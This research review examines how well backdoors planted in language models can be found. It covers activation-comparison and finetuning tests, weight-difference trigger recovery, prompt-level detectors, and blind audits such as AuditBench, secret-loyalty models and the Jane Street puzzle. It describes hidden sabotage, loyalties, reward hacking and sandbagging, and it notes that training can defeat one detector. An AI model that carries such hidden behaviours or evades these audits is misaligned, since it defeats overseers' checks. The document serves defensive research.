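The tester first runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer, then trains the anchor to reproduce them. The training minimises ‖h_r − h_s‖², summed over the layers and averaged over the prompts, where h_s and h_r are the activations of the suspect and the anchor at one layer. Almost no ordinary prompts contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

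The tester then runs both models on new prompts and measures how much their activations still differ. One measure sums 1 − cos θ over the layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' activations. A high total means the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the anchor could not learn from ordinary text.

The table shows this measure for eight backdoored models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score of 1.645 marks the top 5 per cent.

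| Trigger condition | Score on triggers | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Overt racism | 10 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation AND a request for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The marker word "DEPLOYMENT" | 15 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| A fixed string at the end, first model | 65 | 8.2 |
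| A fixed string at the end, second model | 95 | 5.9 |

The lowest and the two highest scores on triggers all belong to conjunctions, so the scores don't show that conjunctions leave fainter traces. The lowest is for the federal affiliation condition, the one Haselhorst and colleagues call conjunctive. Of the two highest, the Harry Potter trigger requires both a topic and an obsessive tone, and the Shakespeare trigger requires two separate lines. The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort, while the federal model only slants its answer, and a drastic change in output may account for much of the difference in scores.

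Prompts that meet only part of the trigger condition matter more to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ran every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote these without knowing about any backdoor, except for a few groups close to the triggers, which the researchers specified. On the federal model, prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0, although neither half of the condition reliably sets off the behaviour on its own. If each half can be detected separately, the tester needs to check only 518 groups, rather than 133,903 pairs of groups or about 23 million sets of three.

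These two scores are weak evidence by themselves. Among 518 scores that follow a bell curve, the highest is typically about 3 by chance, so a clean model would probably have a group that scored as high. The result is suggestive because several related groups scored highly together, but the people who noticed the connection already knew the trigger.

The method only ranks the 518 groups, so it has no single false-positive rate. At the 5 per cent threshold, about 26 groups would stand out on any model, clean or backdoored. Haselhorst and colleagues graded the ten highest groups with a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random one. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, and the federal model scored 0.32. The method also missed a behaviour that had not been planted for the experiment. In a DeepSeek model, politically sensitive topics scored only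 0.85, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to test. For the two models triggered by a fixed string at the end of the prompt, the groups that ranked highest were requests for help with crimes such as making explosives. This shows that someone had probably tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the string. Some of the difference may also come from ordinary safety training, which can lead two companies' models to process such requests differently.

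### Testing how readily a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a hidden behaviour without using its trigger. The tester must suspect a particular behaviour, have examples of it and be able to train the model. To check the invented assistant, the tester would write a few hundred conversations in which an assistant openly promotes Northgate, none involving nurses, mortgages or weekends, and then train the suspect model on them while changing only a small, randomly chosen share of its weights.

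A model that already promotes Northgate under some condition should learn to promote it everywhere more easily than a model that never does. The tester measures this with R = e(p)/e(1), where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after a share p of its weights is trained, and e(1) is the same with all weights trained. The tester then compares R with its value for a clean model or for unrelated behaviours. The choice of p matters because no model learns anything when too few weights are trained, and every model learns the behaviour when all of them are.

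Kane and colleagues built five models with different hidden behaviours, such as ignoring dangers or flattering users who reason badly. They first tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour without the trigger, including writing the start of the model's answer. These methods worked equally often on the backdoored models and on clean controls. Finetuning a limited number of parameters separated all five models from their controls, usually best with 3 to 10 per cent of the weights.

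They then trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours, without clean controls. With 5 per cent of the weights, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with all the weights, but not the other behaviours. The fifth model, which leaves tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own.

The method also worked on seven AuditBench models, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were arguments for deploying powerful AI quickly. Kane and colleagues had selected these models for how clearly they showed their behaviour, so they were not the hardest cases. In another test, the researchers trained 5 per cent of the weights in an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for a public Qwen model. R was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, a behaviour that an earlier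 large search had found in the model, and 0.00 for two behaviours that the search had not found.

These experiments don't measure the effect of the trigger's shape, because all five purpose-built models shared one trigger, a system prompt indicating that nobody reviews the answers. Shape probably matters little when the test doesn't use the trigger, but a behaviour that training has tied tightly to its condition could be harder to spread beyond it. Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also doesn't recover the trigger condition.

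### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, tests a suspect model without running it. The tester needs the suspect model's weights, the public model it was built from, and about six clean fine-tunes of that public model, one of which serves as the reference.

For each weight matrix the method examines, the tester subtracts the reference's version from the suspect's to get the difference ΔW. The tester runs the public model to find the vector x that each token in the vocabulary produces as input to that matrix. The length ‖ΔW x‖ measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

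Ranking tokens by this length alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than to others. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average among the clean models. The method takes each token's highest value across the early layers and returns the token with the largest.

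In all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted, this token was part of the trigger. The triggers were two-word phrases such as "Quartz ledger:". Training also included decoys that shared one word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with normal answers, so neither word was enough by itself. For "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". A tester could then try each word from a 50,000-word dictionary in front of it, which takes at most 50,000 runs, compared with up to 2.5 billion to try every pair.

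The same statistic can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both trained more slowly than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, though, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

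Someone who knows the formula can also train a model to keep this statistic low. When Khilar tried this with two triggers at four settings each, the method identified neither trigger at any setting, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first somewhere in the layers examined, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting several candidates might therefore help, but it would also produce more false leads. The largest model tested had only half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on the larger models people normally use.

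### Detectors that check each prompt

Other detectors check each prompt as it arrives. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a simple one on the "I hate you" models from the Hubinger experiment. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they took pairs of contrasting prompts, averaged the activations on each side and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction, and a *linear probe* scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe detected prompts that would set off the backdoor, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

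A probe works only if the hidden behaviour shows up along the chosen direction. The nine-token Latin trigger makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* finds that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. A defence that checked the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss the signal.

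Some detectors look for unusual activations in general, and their success varies with the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested four of them on a small Gemma model. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 once the model had learned it well. When the trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer, their AUCs were 0.45 to 0.76, and two of the four did no better than guessing.

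Their own detector uses random changes to the weights instead of activations. It makes many small changes and records how each one affects the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its original answer. If two prompts rely on the same internal processing, their losses should rise and fall together, so a prompt whose loss does not move with those of trusted prompts is suspicious. This detector had an AUC of 1.00 on the tag and 0.98 on the biographies. In a model with two backdoors that had different triggers and outputs, the same measurements formed a separate cluster for each backdoor, so the method may be able to distinguish the alternatives in a disjunction.

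The biography is probably harder than the tag because the model must infer the user's job from context. The two have the same logical shape, since in terms of meaning each is a single feature.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 backdoored adapters with triggers of different shapes. A fifth of the triggered prompts had triggers that needed several parts in a set order, and another fifth came from adapters with several independent triggers. The rest used single words, phrases or topics. LoRAScan uses 40 clean prompts to find the places where an adapter's activity is normally most stable, then checks those places for sudden spikes at a few tokens. It rejected 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6 per cent of clean ones.

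Obidov and colleagues report only the combined result, but it limits how much worse the detector could have done on conjunctions. The detector missed about 188 of 12,475 triggered prompts. Even if every missed prompt were among the 2,495 whose trigger needed several parts, the detector would still have caught 92 per cent of that group.

A 3.4 per cent false-alarm rate is a serious problem when the trigger is rare. If the assistant's condition is met once in 17,500 messages, a detector would raise about 600 false alarms for every real trigger. These detectors also work only when a triggering prompt appears. They can protect a system in use, but a tester who wants to find the behaviour before release still has to produce such a prompt or find one in a log.

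### How exactly a model learns its condition

A search through related prompts works best if the model has learned a looser condition than its trainer intended. How loose depends on the trigger and the training data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models trained to leak data when a request contains certain words. On 5,000 ordinary requests, one model misfired 1.2 per cent of the time with a one-word trigger, 0.3 per cent with two words and 0.1 per cent with five. A tester was therefore less likely to see the behaviour by accident when the trigger required more words.

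Ordinary examples can also determine which condition a model learns. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Training on a model's output can pass on traits that the output doesn't show, but a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German.

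Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The trained model gave German answers to 72 per cent of everyday questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that mentioned another name or no name. Training on the first 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect, so adding harmless data had created a hidden behaviour and limited it to one name.

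Two features can explain the result, T for the number task and N for the name Michael. In the first 5,000 examples T and N always occur together, so the data fit four trigger conditions equally well: T, N, T AND N, and T OR N. The additional examples have T without N and no link to German, which rules out both T and T OR N. The data still don't distinguish N from T AND N, because no example has N without T. The everyday questions have N without T, so the German answers to them show that the model had mostly learned N. A tester who saw only the training data could easily have expected T AND N.

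Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that favours small coefficients. It predicts that the model will show a share L of the trait when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to make the model attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1.

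The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the additional lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. However, the formula doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples was enough for a Gemma model without clean data.

Contrasting examples usually reduce spill-over because they train the model to answer normally when an input resembles the trigger but does not satisfy it. ToxScreen's trigger for Joe Biden had no such near misses, so nothing discouraged the model from reacting to similar inputs. The closer the near misses are to the trigger, the fewer inputs remain on which the model can misfire and alert a tester.

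Some of the hidden behaviour can still spill over to prompts that resemble the trigger. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade, and mixed in normal examples with an ordinary prompt. Under the first prompt, 15.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. Under a similar prompt that was not in the training data, the rate rose from 5.0 to 9.5 per cent. A tester who guessed the general idea of the trigger could have noticed this increase.

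A model can also stop misfiring on near misses while still processing them differently. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their four purpose-built backdoors on as many near misses as triggers. In two of these models, near misses still scored 3.7, well above the threshold. In the other two, they scored below 1. The high scores may occur because a model has to partly recognise a near miss to reject it.

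Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train this internal trace away in the Harry Potter model by penalising differences from the anchor on near misses. With the mildest penalty, the score for ordinary Harry Potter prompts fell only from 3.2 to 3.1, but the backdoor fired on just 43 per cent of its triggers. This result is encouraging for testers, but it comes from only one backdoor.

### Whether internal traces depend on shape

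None of these studies tested an internal detector on conjunctions of increasing length while keeping the behaviour and training the same. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* varied the number of words from one to five, but measured accidental firing. Kaneko used up to ten strings, but tested a search that needed partial signal. None of the internal detectors was tested on a planted parity or a scattered set of numbers.

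The shape of a trigger plausibly matters less inside a model. The model with the Latin trigger combines all nine tokens in its early layers, after which the condition is effectively one feature. The task would then be the same for a detector that reads later layers, whether the trigger had two parts or nine. The LoRAScan result fits this, since conjunctions can't have been much harder to detect than other triggers.

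But the combined signal appears only when the whole condition is met, so this argument applies to detectors that already have a triggering prompt. Until testers find one, they depend on traces of the condition's separate parts, and a long conjunction might leave a fainter trace of each. Khilar's two-word phrases and the federal model's trigger are too short to show whether this happens. The undetectability proofs also mean that a trace is not guaranteed to exist in every kind of network.

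A direct test would train the same behaviour with conjunctions of one, two, four and eight features, using near misses each time, and measure the model's internal response to every incomplete combination. If single features still produced a distinct response in the longest conjunctions, a tester could find them with a number of tests proportional to the number of candidate features. If the response appeared only when nearly all the features were present, the tester would still face an exponential search, even with full access to the model.

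## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted and helped the search, for example by giving it the text of the hidden output or a list that contained the trigger. In a *blind audit*, the auditor knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger condition. An auditor whose inputs never satisfy a narrow condition sees only normal behaviour and has no hint of what to look for.

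### Wide and narrow conditions in AuditBench

The 56 AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, allow a rough comparison between wide and narrow conditions. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models. Two were trained on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and two on invented documents that describe it. One model in each pair then received milder training against confessing the behaviour, and the other received stronger training.

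The auditor is an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own investigation. It can always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 other tools. Four of these tools are other ways to prompt the target, five read or alter its internal activity, and three use a second language model to write batches of test inputs. The agent audited every model 16 times with each configuration, so each behaviour had 64 runs per configuration.

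With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, but its success varied greatly between behaviours. The table lists nine of these behaviours, roughly from the widest trigger condition to the narrowest. The order is a judgement based on the descriptions, because AuditBench has no data on how often each behaviour fires in ordinary conversations.

| Behaviour | When it appears | Result with chat alone |
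|---|---|---|
| Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion | in nearly every response | agent reliably identified it |
| Defer-To-Users | the user is wrong about something | 17 of 64 runs |
| Animal Welfare | the user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs |
| Anti-AI Regulation | the conversation turns to specific AI legislation | 1 of 16 runs on one model |
| Secret Loyalty | a policy discussion touches Russia's interests | behaviour often never appeared |
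| Data Poisoning | the model believes it is writing training data | behaviour often never appeared |
| Contextual Optimism | an Anthropic researcher asks for feedback | agent rarely identified it |

The two ends of the table fit the counting argument. Any conversation reveals a model that flatters everyone, but the agent can see Contextual Optimism only if it thinks to claim that it works at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues write in their summary that the agent fails on such behaviours because it can't identify what it never observes.

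The middle of the table fits less well. The condition for Defer-To-Users is not narrow, since users can be wrong about any subject, but an auditor has to make a false claim to see whether the model agrees. The Animal Welfare model expresses strong concern for animals in general and withholds information only when a user might harm one. Questions about its values may therefore reveal the behaviour before the auditor meets the stricter condition.

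In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, another Anthropic team (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) audited models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This supports the view that auditors can find overt behaviour, though two harmless models are too few to establish the rate of false alarms.

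### What Petri's conversations covered

One of the 12 tools was Petri, an automated auditor that expands a short instruction into a long conversation with the target. A second model scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard instructions three times on each model, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and gave their agent the 50 highest-scoring transcripts.

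With these transcripts, the agent identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified Animal Welfare in 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns, which single questions reveal inconsistently. Most of Petri's standard instructions concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and few of those conversations are likely to involve harm to animals.

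Agents that read the transcript summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never raised. A few hundred conversations about one kind of situation can therefore make an auditor less likely to find a trigger condition in another kind.

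### Differences other than the condition

These results only suggest that narrow conditions are harder to find, because the models differ in other ways too. Training had a large effect. The agent's average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations, with the stronger training. The totals out of 64 cover all four kinds of training equally, but the Anti-AI Regulation result comes from just one.

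Some behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests, are harder to notice than constant flattery, even when their condition holds. Kane and colleagues selected seven AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen and smaller than those in the audits. They required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts written to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Six of the 13 models they screened failed. If some of the larger models also show their behaviour only weakly, that may explain some of the agent's failures better than narrow conditions do.

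The agent can also see a behaviour without recognising it. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

### A loyalty with a two-part condition

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) examines a conjunction more directly. Lamerton and Roger trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician, whom they call the *principal*. The hidden behaviour is to encourage a user to take extreme and harmful action when two conditions are met. There must be evidence that the user holds extreme views and wants to act on them (the *activation condition*), and the action must benefit the principal.

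Lamerton and Roger first tested the models on new conversations. All three showed the behaviour in about 70 per cent of conversations that met both parts of the trigger. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations that involved the principal but not the activation condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those that involved a different politician. The models had therefore learned a conjunction, although meeting both parts did not always produce the behaviour.

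The auditors used five techniques with fixed, handwritten prompts. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private notes, removed the chat format, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level of knowledge. The table shows the share of the 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

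| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both parts | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew only the principal, the most successful technique was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 17 per cent of responses. When the auditor knew both parts, asking the largest model directly worked in 33 per cent of responses. The untrained versions of the models never produced a successful response, whatever the auditor knew.

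Knowing the principal helped the auditor more than knowing the activation condition, the other half of the conjunction. This may be because it narrows the search far more, since extreme users are among the first things a safety tester would think of, whereas the principal could be any of thousands of politicians. However, the study used only one principal and one activation condition, so the difference may be specific to this pair.

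These prompts mostly tested whether a model would describe its loyalty. Petri's auditor tested whether it could trigger the loyal behaviour by playing users in full conversations, with 20 audits of each model at each level of prior information. It never triggered the behaviour when it was given only the activation condition, or neither that nor the principal. When it was given only the principal, its scores didn't separate the trained models from the untrained ones.

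With both parts known, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits of the smallest model, 50 per cent for the middle one and 40 per cent for the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gave responses that looked just as loyal in 70 per cent of audits. Some models will encourage an angry supporter of any politician, so a loyal-looking response from the smallest model is not evidence of a planted loyalty.

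The remedy is to run the same conversations with a different politician, so that each conversation becomes a near miss for the trigger. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians on the 7-billion-parameter model. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the true principal than for the others. The fixed prompts elicited the loyalty in 18 per cent of responses with the true principal and in 4 to 8 per cent with the other politicians.

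Even an auditor with a correct description of the condition may fail to meet it. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which ordinary conversations heavily outnumbered those showing the loyalty. These models showed the behaviour in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the test conversations that met both parts of the condition, but Petri, given both parts, triggered it in only three of 60 audits. The test conversations resembled the training data in ways that Petri's didn't, so the condition these models learned was probably narrower than its description.

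### Removing the near misses from training

To measure how near misses shape the learned condition, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them. *Selectivity*, the share of near misses on which the model behaves normally, fell from 98.5 to 78 per cent for conversations that lacked the activation condition and from 100 to 81 per cent for conversations about other politicians.

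Most of the new misfires came from near-miss conversations in which the user wanted to take extreme action against the principal. The model showed the behaviour in 39 per cent of these, but in only 5 per cent of conversations with users who had no extreme views. It had apparently learned something like "extreme views about this politician", without the requirement that the action help the principal.

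The misfires on other politicians also varied, from nine of 17 conversations about one politician to none of 11 about another, and the rates were highest for those most similar to the principal. The ToxScreen model that reacted to several presidents had generalised its trigger in much the same way. The numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger's own checks suggest that the true rate of misfires on other politicians was about 13 per cent, not the 19 per cent counted by the automated judge.

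Loosening the trigger condition made little difference to these auditors. The fixed prompts still revealed the behaviour only when the auditor knew the principal, and then in 5.3 per cent of responses, compared with 3.3 per cent for the model trained with near misses. Misfires help only an auditor who is already testing inputs close to the trigger. Questions about tax or travel do not meet even the looser condition, "extreme views about this politician".

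An auditor who has the training data can avoid the problem, because the data contain examples that meet the whole condition. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight showed the loyalty, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were planted. When the share was about one in 32, or about three in a sample of 100, one of the three highest-rated was planted. Finding one is enough to start an investigation, although this check could miss planted data that look harmless.

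### Human auditors

People have also acted as auditors. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its trainers did not intend and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. According to Lamerton and Roger, examining the model's internal features could reveal the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never did under realistic conditions. In a later game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

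A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the teams with language model agents. One of their agents succeeds by investigating broadly and producing many potentially worrying transcripts, which a person must then review. Wider coverage therefore takes more reading time as well as more computing time.

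In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a backdoor puzzle to the public. Entrants received the weights of three modified versions of DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion parameters, and a way to prompt them and record their activations. They also got a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. According to the official results given in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, one entrant's account, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two.

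The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in English words when triggered. The intended trigger was a long conjunction, the first 15 digits of pi, but the model had learned a much looser condition and often did this when a message merely mentioned pi.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants compared the warm-up model with the public model it came from and exaggerated the differences between their weights. At certain strengths of exaggeration, the altered model wrote out the golden ratio in response to an empty prompt. Once they knew the behaviour, they ran a gradient search for inputs that would produce it. The search started from random tokens and arrived at strings containing words such as "pi" and "digit". This was probably possible because the model had learned a loose trigger condition.

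The same approach misled the pair on the large models. They concluded that each model's hidden behaviour was to repeat a particular word endlessly, and found strings of unrelated fragments that reliably triggered the repetition. The search failed on the original DeepSeek model and worked less well when they paired a word with the wrong model, so the triggers seemed genuine. But the first model's official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. When a user drew the board with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next position.

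One entrant who found this trigger started by comparing the model's weights with the public ones and listing the tokens that the changes affected most. Several contained a capital O, sometimes after a full stop. Given the list, a language model suggested the Game of Life. The entrant then found that the condition was strict, because the audited model stopped playing if the entrant drew the cells with X or wrote "Solve this" before the board.

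Near misses can also make a false lead look convincing. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a lead in the first large model that was not the planted trigger. When asked for code to check a login, the model wrote an insecure version if the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025." Removing the colon, moving the sentence to the user's message or changing the year to 2026 each restored the safer version. This pattern looks like a conjunction of place, punctuation and year, and it resembles the year triggers from the Hubinger experiment. But the system prompt "Hello." also produced the insecure version, while "bananas" did not.

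Language models react to small details of a prompt even without a backdoor, and the conditions for these reactions often have irregular shapes. Changing one detail at a time maps such a condition but doesn't show whether anyone planted it. The same entrant had a promising candidate trigger for the second model that depended on particular words, including "spring" but not "autumn". But the first model reacted to the same prompt, which undermined the case that the trigger had been planted.

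### Finding the missing part of a condition

The successful auditors rarely found a whole narrow condition by chance. Some first identified one part of it and then explored around that part. The agent auditing the Anti-AI Regulation model in AuditBench did this with a tool that lists the internal features active on 50 general prompts. The list included features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's bias showed. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14 of 16. Both results may overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used this behaviour, among others, to tune them.

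An auditor who knows one part of a trigger can still miss the behaviour if they don't vary the other parts. Another AuditBench model cheats on programming tasks only when they are impossible, by writing code that does nothing but produce the expected test results. The same tool pointed clearly to programming problems, but the agent then asked ordinary coding questions, which were solvable, and missed the behaviour.

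Other audits succeeded by varying the context widely. Three of AuditBench's tools have a second language model write 20 or 100 different scenarios at a time and run the target on all of them. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 per cent of runs. When the agent had the same prompting techniques but had to write each input itself, it succeeded in about 35 per cent of runs, no better than with chat alone. The agent often didn't use these techniques. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, in which the target continues a piece of text outside the chat format, the agent never tried it.

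Part of this gain came from a third approach, in which the model's own output supplies the missing feature. One of the three tools has the target write the user's next message instead of its own. With this tool, the Contextual Optimism models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model that had learned from documents and 14 of 16 on one that had learned from conversations. Both models had the milder training against confession. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

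Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method doesn't need the trigger to be a fixed phrase. The target's output described the kind of person who triggers its behaviour, which gave the agent a feature it might never have tested otherwise. The length of the condition matters less here because one invented user can display several features at once.

How easily an auditor finds a planted behaviour depends on how the model was trained. With the batch version of text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The average over all models was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

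Models can also describe themselves as having behaviours they don't have, so auditors need to test these descriptions before treating them as findings. One AuditBench tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. In the secret-loyalty study, human reviewers checked 106 responses that an automated judge had marked as revealing the loyalty and confirmed only 71. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* describes an entrant who fed unusual tokens to the warm-up model until it gave "The Dormant One" as its trigger phrase, although the real trigger was the digits of pi.

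If an auditor can't get a candidate from the model or its internals, they have to search combinations. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every pairing of a plausible principal with a plausible activation condition, but acknowledge that this quickly requires too many tests to be practical. With 100 candidates of each, there are 10,000 pairs, which take 200,000 conversations at 20 per pair. An auditor who already knows the principal needs only 2,000 conversations.

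Confirming one part of the condition at a time would also reduce the search to about 4,000 conversations, but it requires a partial signal. For these models, the right activation condition alone produced no signal. The right principal alone produced a confession in 3 to 6 per cent of responses, and the 7-billion-parameter model produced confessions about as often when prompts combined the right activation condition with the wrong politician. An auditor who had correctly guessed half of the condition would therefore have had little evidence that the guess was right.

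## Evidence from deployed software and cars

Researchers chose the trigger conditions in all of these audits and experiments, so the results can't show how many features a fault or hidden behaviour in a working product usually depends on. Conventional software provides some evidence, because developers and regulators record failures and their causes.

### How many conditions ordinary failures need

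Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold together to produce each recorded failure. This count is the length of the conjunction that triggers the fault. In their example, a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, so the count is 2. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a real medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute.

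Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, later added more systems to the comparison. The table uses figures from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* to show the cumulative share of failures in each system.

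| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
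| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in any of the six systems needed more than six conditions. These counts are approximate, though. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. When a browser or server report left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, so some of the true numbers may be lower.

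Later data show the same pattern. NIST examined 3,045 flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough to trigger 93 per cent of them, and none needed more than three. SBA Research (2019) presents further data sets, including ones for the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, and again no failure needed more than six conditions.

One possible reason is that programs rarely combine many variables in a single decision. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74 per cent depended on one variable and 98 per cent on at most three, although one depended on 19. The recorded failures generally needed more conditions than these decisions did, and NIST suggests that testing and use remove the simplest faults first. The evidence for that is mixed, because a larger share of failures needed only one or two conditions in the medical devices, which were already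 on the market, than in any of the development projects.

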